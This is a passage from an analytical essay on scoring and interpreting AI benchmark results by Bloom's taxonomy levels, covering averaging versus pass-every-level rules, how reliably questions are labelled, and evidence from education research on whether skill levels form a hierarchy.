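BASKET's Apply level includes 300 answers about 100 programs, so m is 3. The value of ρ is unknown. Qiu found about 0.74 for the mathematics templates, and at that value the 300 answers would be equivalent to about 120 independent ones. For programming tasks drawn from the same software project, ρ was about 0.03, which would make them equivalent to about 280. Each group of three BASKET answers is about a single program, so the effective number may be closer to 120.

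### The argument for requiring every level

The average is still not a safe substitute for the boundary. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let strength in one area compensate for failure in another. In the scores he uses, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58% across ten areas of cognitive ability despite getting 0% for storing long-term memories. He argues that a system with such a gap is not generally intelligent, however good its other scores are.

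Educational testing calls the two approaches compensatory scoring, which adds up the scores on all parts, and conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass on each part. Zieky and Perie (2006), in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of a test for people learning English, where reading very well should not make up for being unable to speak the language. They add that compensation makes good sense in many academic subjects, because people can often use their strengths to make up for their weaknesses.

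It also matters which mistake does more harm. Zieky and Perie point out that when a test is used to license airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. The same could be true of a model that reviews software for security flaws. A model with true scores of 90% at five levels and 75% at the sixth has an average of 87.5%. Again with 80 questions per level and τ at 0.8, a rule based on the average would almost always pass this model, while a rule that requires a pass at every level would fail it about four times in five.

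The BASKET scores support this to a fair extent. In 23 of the 27 combinations of setting and threshold, the six-level average reaches τ, but in 12 of those 23 at least one level falls below it. Llama is the clearest case. Its average is just above 70% at both temperatures, and its aggregate accuracy at the lower temperature is 76%, but its threat reports get less than half the marks. On finding and documenting threats, the main job of such a report, it scored 13.7 out of 30. A company that chose Llama by its average with τ at 0.7 would get poor threat reports, which it could have anticipated from a boundary of Analyze.

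The warning is less useful for other models. GPT-4o-Mini accounts for two of the 12 cases, and in both it fails only one level, by at most two points. The boundary can also hide a serious weakness, because each level score is an average. At the lower temperature, GPT-4o-Mini passes Evaluate with τ at 0.8, although it earned only 2.1 out of 10 points for the overviews in its reports.

If the reason for requiring every level is that one weak level is unacceptable, the natural measure is a model's lowest score rather than the boundary. By that measure, GPT-4o-Mini at the higher temperature is second only to GPT-5-Mini, with a minimum of 78.4%. Qwen's minimum at the same temperature is 61.0%, but the boundary ranks it higher than GPT-4o-Mini because Qwen's weak levels come later in the order. Both rules give the same result on whether a model passes every level, but when it doesn't, the boundary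 depends on where the first failure occurs and not on how bad the failures are.

That could still suit a buyer who needs recall and code repair but doesn't need threat reports, though the buyer could just as well check the scores for those levels directly.

Fourati prefers a compromise between the average and the minimum. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the separate scores:

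M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

M_p is the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, M_p approaches the lowest score. Fourati considers the minimum too crude for tracking progress, because it changes only when the weakest area improves. His measure averages M_p over values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%.

BASKET's profiles are much more even, so using the harmonic mean changes little. At the lower temperature, Gemini leads GPT-4o-Mini by 83.3% to 83.0% on the ordinary average and trails it by 82.7% to 82.8% on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean reflects Gemini's poor threat reports, but the 68.6% score for those reports is more informative.

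Requiring a pass in every part also reduces reliability. Zieky and Perie warn that the least reliable part controls whether a student passes. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that teachers in the health professions often insist on a pass in every paper, even though compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam measured students fairly reliably, but the overall decisions from two equivalent sets of exams would agree with an estimated kappa of only 0.47. By their model, about 5.3% of students would fail, and only 36% of those would really be below the standard. This unreliability came mostly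 from the low failure rate, since the few weak students were close to the pass mark. The overall decision was about as accurate as the best single exam, so the least reliable exam reduced its accuracy less than Zieky and Perie's warning suggests.

The students could also retake each exam twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, more than half of those below the standard would eventually pass. A developer who reran each failed level and kept the best score would make a conjunctive rule lenient in the same way.

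Requiring a pass on every part quickly becomes stricter as the number of parts grows. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons performed eight simulated procedures. Nine reached the pass mark for the total score, but only one passed all eight procedures. The researchers also tried requiring the overall pass mark and a pass in at least half the procedures, and nine trainees again passed. Applied to BASKET with τ at 0.8, that rule would pass GPT-4o-Mini at both temperatures, but also Gemini at the lower temperature, despite its threat reports.

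## How test questions are assigned to levels

Someone has to assign each question to a level before a test can produce a level profile or a knowledge boundary. Aggregate accuracy doesn't require this, because moving a question to another level doesn't change how many answers are right. Suppose a test has equal numbers of Apply and Analyze questions, and a model can answer 90% of the Apply questions and 65% of the Analyze questions. If a quarter of the questions under each label really belong under the other, the model scores about 84% at Apply and 71% at Analyze. The average is 77.5% with or without the errors. But with τ at 70%, the labeling errors alone make the model pass Analyze, so its boundary can rise by a level.

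Test designers usually get their labels from people who know the subject, from the verb in the question or, increasingly, from a language model.

### How far judges agree

As more judges label a set of questions, they all agree less often, even if each judge is equally consistent. If each judge independently gives a question its usual label with probability p, then n judges all give that label to about pⁿ of the questions. Two judges who agree on 90% of the questions would have a p of about 0.95, and 22 such judges would be unanimous on only about 31%. The version of kappa for three or more judges avoids this problem because it counts agreement between pairs of judges.

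Training seems to help judges agree. The three coders in *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom’s Taxonomy*, two undergraduates and a graduate student, first wrote their own questions for each level and sorted one another's. They then labelled biology questions in batches of about 50 and discussed each batch. On the 159 questions that all three labelled, their kappa before discussion was 0.70, comfortably above the 0.60 that McHugh treats as a minimum. (Only one person labelled 339 of the 940 questions.)

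The coders' most persistent difficulty was telling Understand from Analyze. The revised taxonomy puts comparing and explaining under Understand, and differentiating and organizing under Analyze, which sound similar. They settled on labeling a question Understand if it requires one relationship, such as a single cause and effect, and Analyze if it requires several relationships and how they fit together. Another team could follow a different rule just as consistently and produce different labels, so a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right.

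Experts who haven't practiced labeling together can agree much less. Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026), in *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, asked three faculty members with doctorates in medical education to label 85 exam questions independently, using the same written guide. Their kappa was 0.117. All three chose the same level for 11 questions, exactly two agreed on 57, and all three differed on the remaining 17. These counts imply that a pair of experts agreed on about 35% of the questions on average. For the 17 questions without a majority, a fifth of the total, the study used the lowest of the three labels as the reference label.

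At the other extreme, *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated multiple-choice questions with Bloom’s Taxonomy* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.74 to 0.86 between two investigators who assessed 300 questions about dental anatomy. But the investigators rated each question on five-point scales, and the kappa was weighted, so close ratings counted as partial agreement. Language models had also written the questions to fit particular levels, which may have made them easier to sort than real exam questions.

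### Why the verb is not enough

Many universities give their teachers lists of verbs for each level, such as "list" under Remember and "judge" under Evaluate. If the lists were right, anyone could label a question by looking up its verb. *A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* (Newton, Da Silva and Peters, 2020) compared 47 such lists, nearly all from British universities and textbooks. The lists contained 401 different verbs. Of these, 251 appeared at only one level, but most of those were rare verbs such as "tweet" and "google", with 85% appearing in five lists or fewer. Four common verbs ("select", "explain", "relate" and "arrange") each appeared at all six levels, depending on the list.

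The lists disagree partly because they mix the 1956 and 2001 versions of the taxonomy, but that can't explain why a verb would appear at every level. More than half the lists cited no source. An earlier survey of 30 American websites, which Newton and colleagues set out to repeat, found no verb that every site put at the same level.

Real exam questions follow the lists no better. In the biology study, 57% of the questions had no action verb and used a word such as "which" or "what" instead. For the 771 questions with a clear prompt word, the researchers measured how evenly each word was spread over the levels, using an index that ecologists apply to species:

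J′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of a word's uses that fall at level i, and S is the number of levels at which the word occurs. J′ is near 0 when almost all the uses are at one level and equals 1 when they are spread evenly across those S levels. The five most frequent words (which, what, how, describe and explain) each occurred at five or more levels, with J′ between 0.58 and 0.85.

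The lower end of that range is consistent with some connection between verb and level. A word with 74% of its uses at one level and the rest spread evenly over four others would also have a J′ of 0.58. So a verb may be a useful hint, but it is a poor basis for labelling a single question. One item in the study asked students to "identify" biochemical concepts and "describe" how parts of a sculpture could represent them. Both verbs suggest Remember, but the coders put the question at Create because students had to invent the analogies.

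### Labels from language models

Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-5 with the existing labels on 4,179 questions from five collections. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model puts the wrong questions at a level or misses the right ones. Without examples, GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76. It scored highest, between 0.76 and 0.84, when the prompt included sample questions from the same collection and a list of the verbs typical of each level in that collection. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, got a similar result without examples, with their best models matching 72% to 73% of the labels on 600 sentences.

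The gain from local examples suggests that labelling habits differ between collections. Results from BERT, a smaller language model, also suggest this. Faraji and colleagues trained it on each collection in turn. It scored 0.76 to 0.91 on unseen questions from the same collection, but 0.28 lower on average on the other four. Differences in subject and wording probably explain some of that drop.

In *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) trained a classifier on 21,380 learning objectives. It scored 0.92 on objectives it had not seen, but when they applied it to the tasks in AI benchmarks, its agreement with human and model labels never exceeded 0.04. They suspect it had learned to sort abstract statements of what students should learn, which is different from sorting tasks.

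In the internal medicine study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each agreed with the experts' combined labels at a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.117 among the experts. Combining three opinions removes some of the individual variation, so the higher kappas don't show that the models label better than experts. The combined labels included no Apply questions, but Gemini assigned 36 of the 85 questions to that level and Meta's Llama 3.3 assigned 53. Llama's reported kappa of 0.266 is higher than these counts allow, because it could have matched the experts on at most 27 questions, which gives an ordinary kappa of no more than 0.24.

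A model can also label the thinking of a person described in the question instead of the thinking required to answer it. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, used a model to label the questions in 23 benchmarks. One example question describes a teacher designing a curriculum for a class, then asks which role this demonstrates. It is labeled Create because the teacher produces an original plan, but the test-taker only has to choose a description of what the teacher did.

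Some newer tests choose the level first and have a model write a question to fit it. Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro this way to build BloomBench, a test for models that read both images and text. In *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026), they report that a check of 969 questions found errors in 15. That low error rate is a good sign for the answers, but it does not show how often an independent judge would assign a question to its intended level.

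### What the test-taker has seen before

Bloom and his colleagues recognized in 1956 that a question's level depends on the student answering it. They described two students who solve the same algebra problem, one by remembering it from class and the other by reasoning from general principles. Their answers may be identical, so an examiner has to know what each student has seen before to tell the two apart.

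A teacher who assigns levels often knows the course as well as the questions. *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions* describes a pharmacy course whose director put every question in the study at the lowest level, which there combined knowledge and comprehension. But a labelling program, which had only the questions to work from, put 14% of the instructors' own questions from one year at Analyze.

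Training data include a large part of the public web, and developers seldom publish a full list, so outsiders usually can't know whether a model has already seen a question. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* that benchmark questions enter training data over time, which inflates scores. A question may also require analysis from one model but only recall from another that trained on a published solution, so no single Bloom level is right for both.

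Siddiq and colleagues paraphrased their Remember questions, which makes it harder for a model to match the exact wording, but a model that knows the answer may still recognize the question. Their code samples and web applications were also public before they ran their tests, so some of the models could have seen this material in training, though the results don't show whether they did. If they did, their scores at Apply, Analyze and Evaluate would partly reflect memory. An inflated average exaggerates how many new questions a model would get right. An inflated highest reliable level does too, and it also misdescribes how the model answered the questions it got right.

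Islam and colleagues try to avoid testing memorized answers by using models to write new questions from textbooks, leaving out the textbooks' own exercises. Developers can repeat the process when old questions leak. New questions protect against memorization better than paraphrased ones do, although a tested model may still have been trained on the textbook.

### Format, difficulty and grading

Create is the hardest level to test because original work has no obvious maximum score. Huber and Niklaus cite TuringAdvice, a benchmark in which people compare a model's advice with a human's. A model could win every comparison and still have room to improve. The formula for the knowledge boundary needs a lowest and highest possible score at each level, so results like these don't fit it.

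BloomBench avoids that problem by using multiple-choice questions at all six levels, but these may test a different skill. At Create, a model might have to pick the best of four endings for a poem, judged by rhyme and how well the story holds together. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and regard it as a prerequisite for producing good work, but the revised taxonomy defines judging options by stated criteria as Evaluate. A boundary of Create on BloomBench would therefore mean that a model can recognize a good ending, whereas on BASKET it means that the model can complete a course project.

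The grading method can matter even more than the format. BloomBench scores a model in two ways. The first uses the letter of the option the model chooses in its reply. The second uses the option whose text the model gives the highest probability, after adjusting for length, regardless of its reply. The table shows both scores for Google's Gemma 3 27B on the English questions.

| Bloom level | Questions | Score from the reply | Score from probabilities |
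|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 2,948 | 86% | 14% |
| Understand | 1,592 | 94% | 45% |
| Apply | 499 | 85% | 39% |
| Analyze | 1,431 | 89% | 52% |
| Evaluate | 592 | 90% | 40% |
| Create | 685 | 84% | 43% |

With τ at 0.8, the same model has a boundary of Create by the first method and None by the second. Abootorabi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model relies on surface patterns. But random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 14% at Remember suggests that the second method steers the model away from right answers. BASKET changes both format and grading from level to level, so some of the differences between its levels may come from how the researchers marked the answers.

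A question's difficulty is separate from its level, since a question about an obscure date is hard but needs only recall. Islam and colleagues' system nevertheless pairs the lower levels only with easy questions and the higher levels only with medium or hard ones. Scores on such a test would tend to be lower at the higher levels even if the type of thinking made no difference to a model.

They published only the hard questions, at Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create, because the easy and medium ones turned out to be too simple to distinguish between models. This makes comparisons among those four levels fairer, provided that "hard" means about the same at each. But the test has no questions for Remember and Understand, so nobody can use it to calculate a knowledge boundary by Siddiq and colleagues' rule.

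### What common benchmarks cover

Average accuracy weights all questions equally, so each level's influence depends on how many questions people happened to write for it. Huber and Niklaus examined the benchmarks that developers used to present models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and divided the benchmarks into 43 tasks. They placed one task at Remember, 11 at Understand, 15 at Apply, 16 at Analyze and none at Evaluate or Create. If every task counts equally, Apply and Analyze make up 72% of the average, and the top two levels have no influence on it.

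Zhang and colleagues labelled about 247,000 individual questions and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They found that most benchmarks consist mainly of Remember and Understand questions, that professional exams have more analysis and evaluation, and that very few questions anywhere involve creation. They say the two lowest levels also dominate mathematical benchmarks, which is surprising because their own example of an Apply question is to calculate a patient's body mass index.

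They report that their labels had more than 90% agreement with human experts on a sample of 800 questions, but they counted a label as correct if it was no more than one level off. By that standard, a judge who answered "Understand" every time would be counted as right on every question at Remember, Understand and Apply. The check is therefore weak evidence about whether more questions belong to the lowest levels or the middle ones.

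The same uncertainty affects MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. BloomBench used Gemini 3 Flash to label 1,080 MMMU questions, and the model labeled 66.4% as Analyze and less than 1.1% as Evaluate or Create. The sample includes 344 questions that involve mathematical reasoning, which BloomBench classifies as Analyze. Classifying them as Apply instead would move almost a third of the sample down a level.

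In all three audits, the top of the taxonomy counts for little, so a model could get much better or worse at creative work with almost no effect on its average. Reporting each level separately corrects this by giving each level its own score and showing which levels have few questions. Giving the levels equal weight in the average also helps, but it matters only when a model's scores differ between levels. It makes little difference for Gemma 3 27B, which gets 88.3% on BloomBench if every question counts equally and 88.1% if every level does.

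A separate score for each level requires labels for individual questions, not just for whole subjects. Huber and Niklaus note that the college biology section of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has both questions that require simple recall and questions that require complex reasoning about particular situations, so a score for the section mixes the two, as an overall average does.

Having few tasks at a level can distort the boundary more than the average, because a low score at any level ends the count. In the only Remember task in Huber and Niklaus's audit, a model must count the objects in a list, such as the vegetables in a shopping basket. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe this task as simple reading comprehension, which sounds more like Understand. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 46% on it, against 60% at Understand and 62% at Apply. With τ at 0.6,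 the model's boundary would be None because of one doubtful label, although the counting task would make up only 2% of an average over the 43 tasks.

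## Whether people must master lower levels first

If people who fail one level also fail every level above it, the knowledge boundary is enough to tell which levels they pass. Bloom's group had a reason to expect roughly this pattern in students, and researchers have tested it since the 1960s.

### Behaviors built from simpler ones

Bloom's 1956 handbook, *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, distinguishes a classification from a taxonomy. A classification can be partly arbitrary as long as people find it useful, but the order of a taxonomy has to match a real order in the things it sorts. Bloom's group wanted a taxonomy and looked for a theory of learning that would supply the order, but no single theory covered all the objectives they had collected.

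Instead, they reasoned from how behaviors combine. A simple behavior, A, can join with another to form a more complex behavior, AB, and adding a third can form ABC. In Airasian's unit on colonial taxes, recalling the duty on molasses would be A. Calculating a merchant's bill would be AB, because it takes that fact and some arithmetic. Judging whether the bill was fair would be ABC.

If the levels work like this, students should answer problems that need only A correctly more often than problems that need AB. Bloom and his colleagues found some evidence for this in their own universities' examinations. Questions about specific facts were generally easier than questions about general principles, which were easier than questions that also required students to apply a principle to a new situation. When they compared individual students' scores on simple and complex tests, more students scored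 high on the simple test and low on the complex one than the reverse. They called this evidence "not entirely satisfactory" but saw a clear trend.

The trend would appear even if the levels were unrelated. Suppose 80% of students pass a simple test, 50% pass a complex one, and passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing the other. Then 40% of students pass only the simple test (0.8 × 0.5) and 10% pass only the complex one (0.2 × 0.5). Under a strict hierarchy, nobody would pass only the complex test, so the useful evidence is how far that share falls below 10%.

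The argument about A and AB also applies to the parts of a single task. Failing a test of miscellaneous facts rules out success at a higher level only if the higher task needs those facts. To calculate the merchant's bill, for example, a student needs to know the duty on molasses but not the year of the Stamp Act.

### The pattern of correlations

In 1954, the psychologist Louis Guttman worked out what such a hierarchy implies for test scores. According to *Modeling the hierarchical structure of learning* (2010), he proposed that tests on the same content differ only in complexity, so they can be ranked from least to most complex. He called such a set of tests a simplex.

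Suppose the abilities A, B, C and D are unrelated and vary equally among students, and a student's score on each test is the sum of the abilities that test requires. If one test requires i abilities and another requires those same abilities plus others, for a total of k, the correlation between their scores is √(i/k).

| | A | AB | ABC | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
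| AB | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| ABC | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| ABCD | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The further apart two tests are in the sequence, the less their scores correlate. The correlation between A and ABC equals the correlation between A and AB times the correlation between AB and ABC (0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58). So once we know a student's AB score, their A score doesn't help predict their ABC score.

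Measurement error can hide this pattern. Suppose the AB test has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in its scores is noise, and the other tests have a reliability of 0.9. The correlation between A and AB falls to 0.47, while the correlation between A and ABC falls only to 0.52. AB now seems to be out of order, even though the abilities haven't changed.

Even a perfect simplex would not justify the knowledge boundary, because a simplex is only a pattern of correlations. If every student scored 20 points higher on ABC, the correlations would stay the same, but many students could fail AB and pass ABC. Justifying the boundary would require something closer to a Guttman scale, in which anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one.

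### Kropp and Stoker's tests

Kropp and Stoker carried out the main test of the hierarchy in 1966. They wrote tests covering all six of the original levels and gave them to high school students. Results for Knowledge, Comprehension, Application and Analysis followed the expected order. Results for Synthesis and Evaluation did not, but Kropp and Stoker doubted their own items for those two levels. Bloom's group may have been wrong about the top two levels, or good questions for them may just be hard to write.

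In 1973, Madaus, Woods and Nuttall reanalyzed the data in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, using regression to measure the links between levels. In a cumulative hierarchy, each level should link directly only to the next one. Their results looked more like a Y, with Knowledge, Comprehension and Application as the stem, Analysis on one arm, and Synthesis and Evaluation on the other.

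If the Y-shaped structure is right, the levels above Application have no single order. A student could be good at synthesis without being good at analysis, so her "highest level reached" would have no clear meaning. A report of her progress would have to give two levels, one for each arm of the Y.

Madaus, Woods and Nuttall then added a measure of general ability to the model and found that the links between levels depended heavily on it. Bright students tend to do well at everything, so scores at any two levels correlate whether or not one level builds on the other. This weakens the case for the hierarchy, though perhaps less than it seems, because tests of general ability also involve comprehension and analysis. Adjusting for general ability may therefore remove some of the skills that link the levels.

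Hill and McGaw (1981) reanalyzed the same data with a statistical method that separates measurement error from underlying abilities. They found support for the simplex once they left out Knowledge, the lowest level (called Remember in the revised taxonomy). This complicates the use of the highest reliable level as a measure, because it depends more on Remember than on any other level.

*A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data* reports a similar analysis of students in grades 6 to 8 in a gifted program who took a test of higher-level thinking. Analysis skills mostly came before synthesis and evaluation, as Bloom's group had proposed and contrary to the Y-shaped structure. However, gifted children are an unusual group, and this result covers only the top three levels.

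### The looser hierarchy of the revision

The revisers had most of this evidence when they began work. Anderson (1999), in *Rethinking Bloom's Taxonomy*, describes their thinking while the new version was still in draft. They kept the claim that the levels increase in complexity but decided to "reserve judgment" on whether each level requires those below it. They thought the answer depended on the subject, what the learner already knows and the conditions of learning.

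Anderson also argues that almost every real problem needs several processes at once. A student may have to analyze a problem to identify its type, remember the relevant facts and evaluate whether the answer is reasonable. So a task can depend on processes above its own level as well as below it. A student who is poor at checking her work will lose marks on calculations, so her low score at Apply will partly reflect a weakness at Evaluate.

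Krathwohl thought the evidence would probably support the published revision's looser order about as well as it had supported the original order. Given the results for Synthesis and Evaluation, his expectation doesn't strongly support the top two levels.

The order of Evaluate and Create can change the result under a rule that stops at the first failure. With τ at 70%, Gemini-2.5-Flash at the lower temperature passes every level except Evaluate. In the 1956 order, which puts Synthesis (the counterpart of Create) before Evaluation, it would have passed five levels in a row instead of four.

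### Later evidence from classrooms and exams

Teachers often take the hierarchy as advice to build up factual knowledge before asking harder questions. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, tested this advice with quizzes. In the first experiment, 48 college students read eight passages of about 1,000 words, each presenting both sides of a debate, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. Students took quizzes on the main ideas of some passages and answered higher-order quiz questions on others. They read the remaining passages once or twice without a quiz.

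A question about the main ideas asked for an author's primary reason for opposing welfare programs, which the passage stated directly. A higher-order question asked how the same author would probably react to losing a job and needing assistance. Two days later, students took a final test on each passage, with either main-idea or higher-order questions.

Quizzes on the main ideas improved scores on the same kind of question but not on higher-order questions, while higher-order quizzes improved higher-order scores. In a second laboratory experiment and one in a sixth-grade classroom, quizzes that mixed both kinds of question improved both kinds of score.

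*Chicken, eggs, and Bloom's Taxonomy*, a research summary for teachers, concludes that students can reach the top of the taxonomy without starting at the bottom. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that extra practice with facts is a poor way to improve higher-order performance. The college students had all read the passages before any quiz, so they had already seen the facts they needed. The results therefore do not show that students can reason well about a debate they know nothing about.

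Agarwal's results do count against simply using the boundary to decide where to start teaching. A teacher who used it that way would start at Remember with a student who fails at that level. The results suggest that a teacher who wants the student to get better at analysis should include analysis questions from the beginning.

Pattisapu Fox and Golden (2020), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions*, looked for a shared basic skill in two psychology exams, taken by 86 and 47 students. They sorted the questions into three skills within Understand: explaining, classifying or comparing, and inferring or interpreting. They then compared a statistical model in which each question required only its own skill with one in which every question also required a common skill, such as remembering. The model without the common skill explained both exams better.

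They take this as evidence against the taxonomy, but the comparison could favor the simpler model even if the common lower skill were necessary. If nearly all the students had the skill, it would not affect who got a question right. The data may have included few students who lacked it, so the exams provide little evidence about whether such students can manage without it. The questions were also sorted by key words, which are a weak guide to what a question requires.

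### A geometry test that assigns levels

Schools have used a rule much like the knowledge boundary for over 40 years, in geometry. Its levels come from Dina van Hiele-Geldof and Pierre van Hiele, two Dutch educators who developed a theory in the 1950s of how students come to understand the subject. Chew and Idris, in *Assessment of Pre-Service Secondary Mathematics Teachers' Van Hiele Levels of Geometric Thinking*, list five levels:

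1. Recognition: the student knows a shape by its overall look.
2. Analysis: the student can identify the shape's properties.
3. Order: the student can relate figures and properties logically, for example by seeing why every square is a rectangle.
4. Deduction: the student understands the role of postulates, theorems and proof.
5. Rigor: the student can make abstract deductions and sees the need for rigor.

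Zalman Usiskin's project at the University of Chicago wrote the van Hiele Geometry Test, the 25-question test mentioned earlier, to assign students to these levels. A student passes a level by answering at least three of its five questions correctly, or at least four if the tester wants to be stricter. A student is at level n if they pass every level up to n and fail every level above it.

Under the geometry rule, a student with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 correct answers at the five levels is at Level 2 if the pass mark is four. A student with 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1 passes Level 3 after failing Level 2, so the tester gives her no level and records that she does "not fit". The knowledge boundary would put her at Level 1. The geometry rule describes such students more accurately, since it doesn't place them in an order they didn't follow.

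In 1982, Usiskin reported results for both pass marks, with and without the fifth level, because these choices often changed the level he assigned to a student. A student's level was still a good guide to her current performance in geometry and a reasonably good guide to her later performance. Students at the lower levels did badly on both geometry content and proof writing.

That is better than one might expect from such short subtests. In the autumn, the five subtests had reliabilities of 0.31, 0.44, 0.49, 0.13 and 0.10, where 1 means no measurement error. Usiskin's team suspected that five items per level were too few. Bobango (1987) compared the test's levels with those that trained evaluators assigned from interviews. The correlation was 0.62 for 16 students before a month of lessons and 0.84 for another 16 afterwards. So the test agrees fairly well with the more thorough interviews,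 but it can easily put an individual student at the wrong level.

### Students who fit no level

Chew and Idris gave the test to 147 trainee mathematics teachers in Malaysia and published each trainee's number of correct answers at every level. They used the stricter pass mark of four. The other pass mark gives quite different results for the same answers.

| Van Hiele level | Trainees, four of five to pass | Trainees, three of five to pass |
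|---|---|---|
| 0 (none passed) | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 52 | 17 |
| 2 | 62 | 59 |
| 3 | 9 | 34 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits no level | 7 | 35 |

With the lower pass mark, 35 trainees reach Level 3 or above instead of 10. The number who fit no level rises from 7 to 35, or from 5% to 24%. Guessing is one likely reason. Each item has five options, so someone who guesses on all five items at a level has a 5.8% chance of getting at least three right and a 0.7% chance of getting at least four.

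Much of the misfit involves the top level. With the higher pass mark, five of the seven trainees who fit no level passed Level 5 but failed Level 4. Leaving out Level 5 reduces the number who fit no level to 2 with the higher pass mark and 13 with the lower one. As in Bloom's taxonomy, the order is least secure at the top, and Level 5 also has the least reliable items.

The seven trainees without a level are still fewer than chance would produce. With the pass mark at four, 131 trainees passed Level 1, 77 passed Level 2, 14 passed Level 3, one passed Level 4 and five passed Level 5. If passing one level were unrelated to passing another, those pass rates would leave about 20 trainees without a level. The lower levels fit the expected order especially well. All 77 trainees who passed Level 2 had also passed Level 1, and 12 of the 14 who passed Level 3 had passed Level 2. General ability in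 mathematics could explain some of this, but a rule that stops testing at the first failed level would have misdescribed few of these trainees.

It would do worse with some other groups. In *Geometric Understanding in Gifted Students Prior to a Formal Course in Geometry*, Mason gave the same test to 120 gifted students in grades 6 to 8. Their answers formed a hierarchy overall, but 35.8% of the students skipped at least one level. The students had not yet taken a geometry course, so perhaps some could reason through harder questions without having learned the names and properties that the easier ones ask about.

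The pass mark can also change what a school concludes about its teaching. *An investigation into the van Hiele levels of thinking* studied high school students in Newfoundland. At the final test, 38.5% of them were still below the level they needed for deductive geometry if three correct answers counted as a pass, and 64.1% if four were required.

A later analysis by Chen, Senk and colleagues (2019), *Examining Psychometric Properties and Level Classification of the van Hiele Geometry Test*, offers the best statistical support for the geometry levels. They used a diagnostic model, which infers from a student's answers which skills she has mastered. Their findings support the hierarchy, although some items were unexpectedly easy or hard for their level or did little to separate stronger students from weaker ones. They suggest revising those items and using different pass marks at different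 levels, so that more students can be assigned a level. Varied pass marks may be useful in a classroom, but if testers choose them to reduce the number of misfits, a low number is no longer evidence for the theory.

In *An Alternative Paradigm to Evaluate the Acquisition of the Van Hiele Levels*, Gutiérrez, Jaime and Fortuny estimate how far a student has acquired each level rather than assigning a single level. This allows for students who are partway through two levels at once.

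### Why the order holds better in geometry

The geometry levels all cover the same content. In the Ohio Department of Education's *van Hiele Model of Geometric Thinking* (2024), each level extends and applies what students developed at the level before. A child first recognizes squares, then learns that they have four equal sides and four right angles, then uses those properties to work out that a square is a kind of rectangle. A child who doesn't know the properties can't reason from them to that conclusion. This dependence is close to what Bloom's group meant by A, AB and ABC.

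Even so, the order applies to a student's progress within a topic more than to the student overall. Mayberry (1981) tested students with 68 items on seven topics, including circles, parallel lines and congruence. She could assign levels to the students, but a student's level sometimes differed between topics. A student who has studied triangles closely but has barely studied circles may well be at Level 3 for triangles and Level 1 for circles.

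The 1956 handbook for Bloom's taxonomy assumed that the same six classes would apply in every subject, from elementary school to college. Anderson doubts this, because research suggests that people often acquire knowledge in ways specific to a subject, and different subjects may call for different processes. For example, a student who passes a test on analyzing a poem but fails a chemistry quiz on remembering facts appears to have skipped a level, but her analysis did not depend on the chemistry facts she failed to remember.

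Guttman's condition that content stay the same therefore matters, and BASKET only partly meets it. A test-taker could fail many of BASKET's Remember questions and still know everything that a particular threat report requires.

The middle levels come closer to meeting the condition, because most of their items use the same 100 programs. But one of the prompts at Apply and Analyze names the flaw that the test-taker had to find at Understand, so someone who could not find it can still repair the code or explain how an attacker would exploit the flaw.

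## Whether AI models fail in the order of the levels

Students usually learn the basic facts of a subject before they analyze it. Language models train on facts, explanations and worked solutions mixed together, so there is less reason to expect them to fail in the order of Bloom's levels. Most studies compare a model's average score at each level, which shows whether the higher levels are harder for it. A few test the same content at several levels, which can also show whether a model that fails a lower level fails the higher ones too.

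### Science questions sorted by level

*STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) pools 20,374 questions from existing benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o labelled each question by subfield and Bloom level, and graduate students checked a tenth of the labels. Li and colleagues tested 16 versions of the Qwen and Llama models, all small enough to download and run on modest hardware. The table shows the results for one of the largest, Qwen3-14B-Instruct.

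| Bloom level | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 79.0% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 49.1% |
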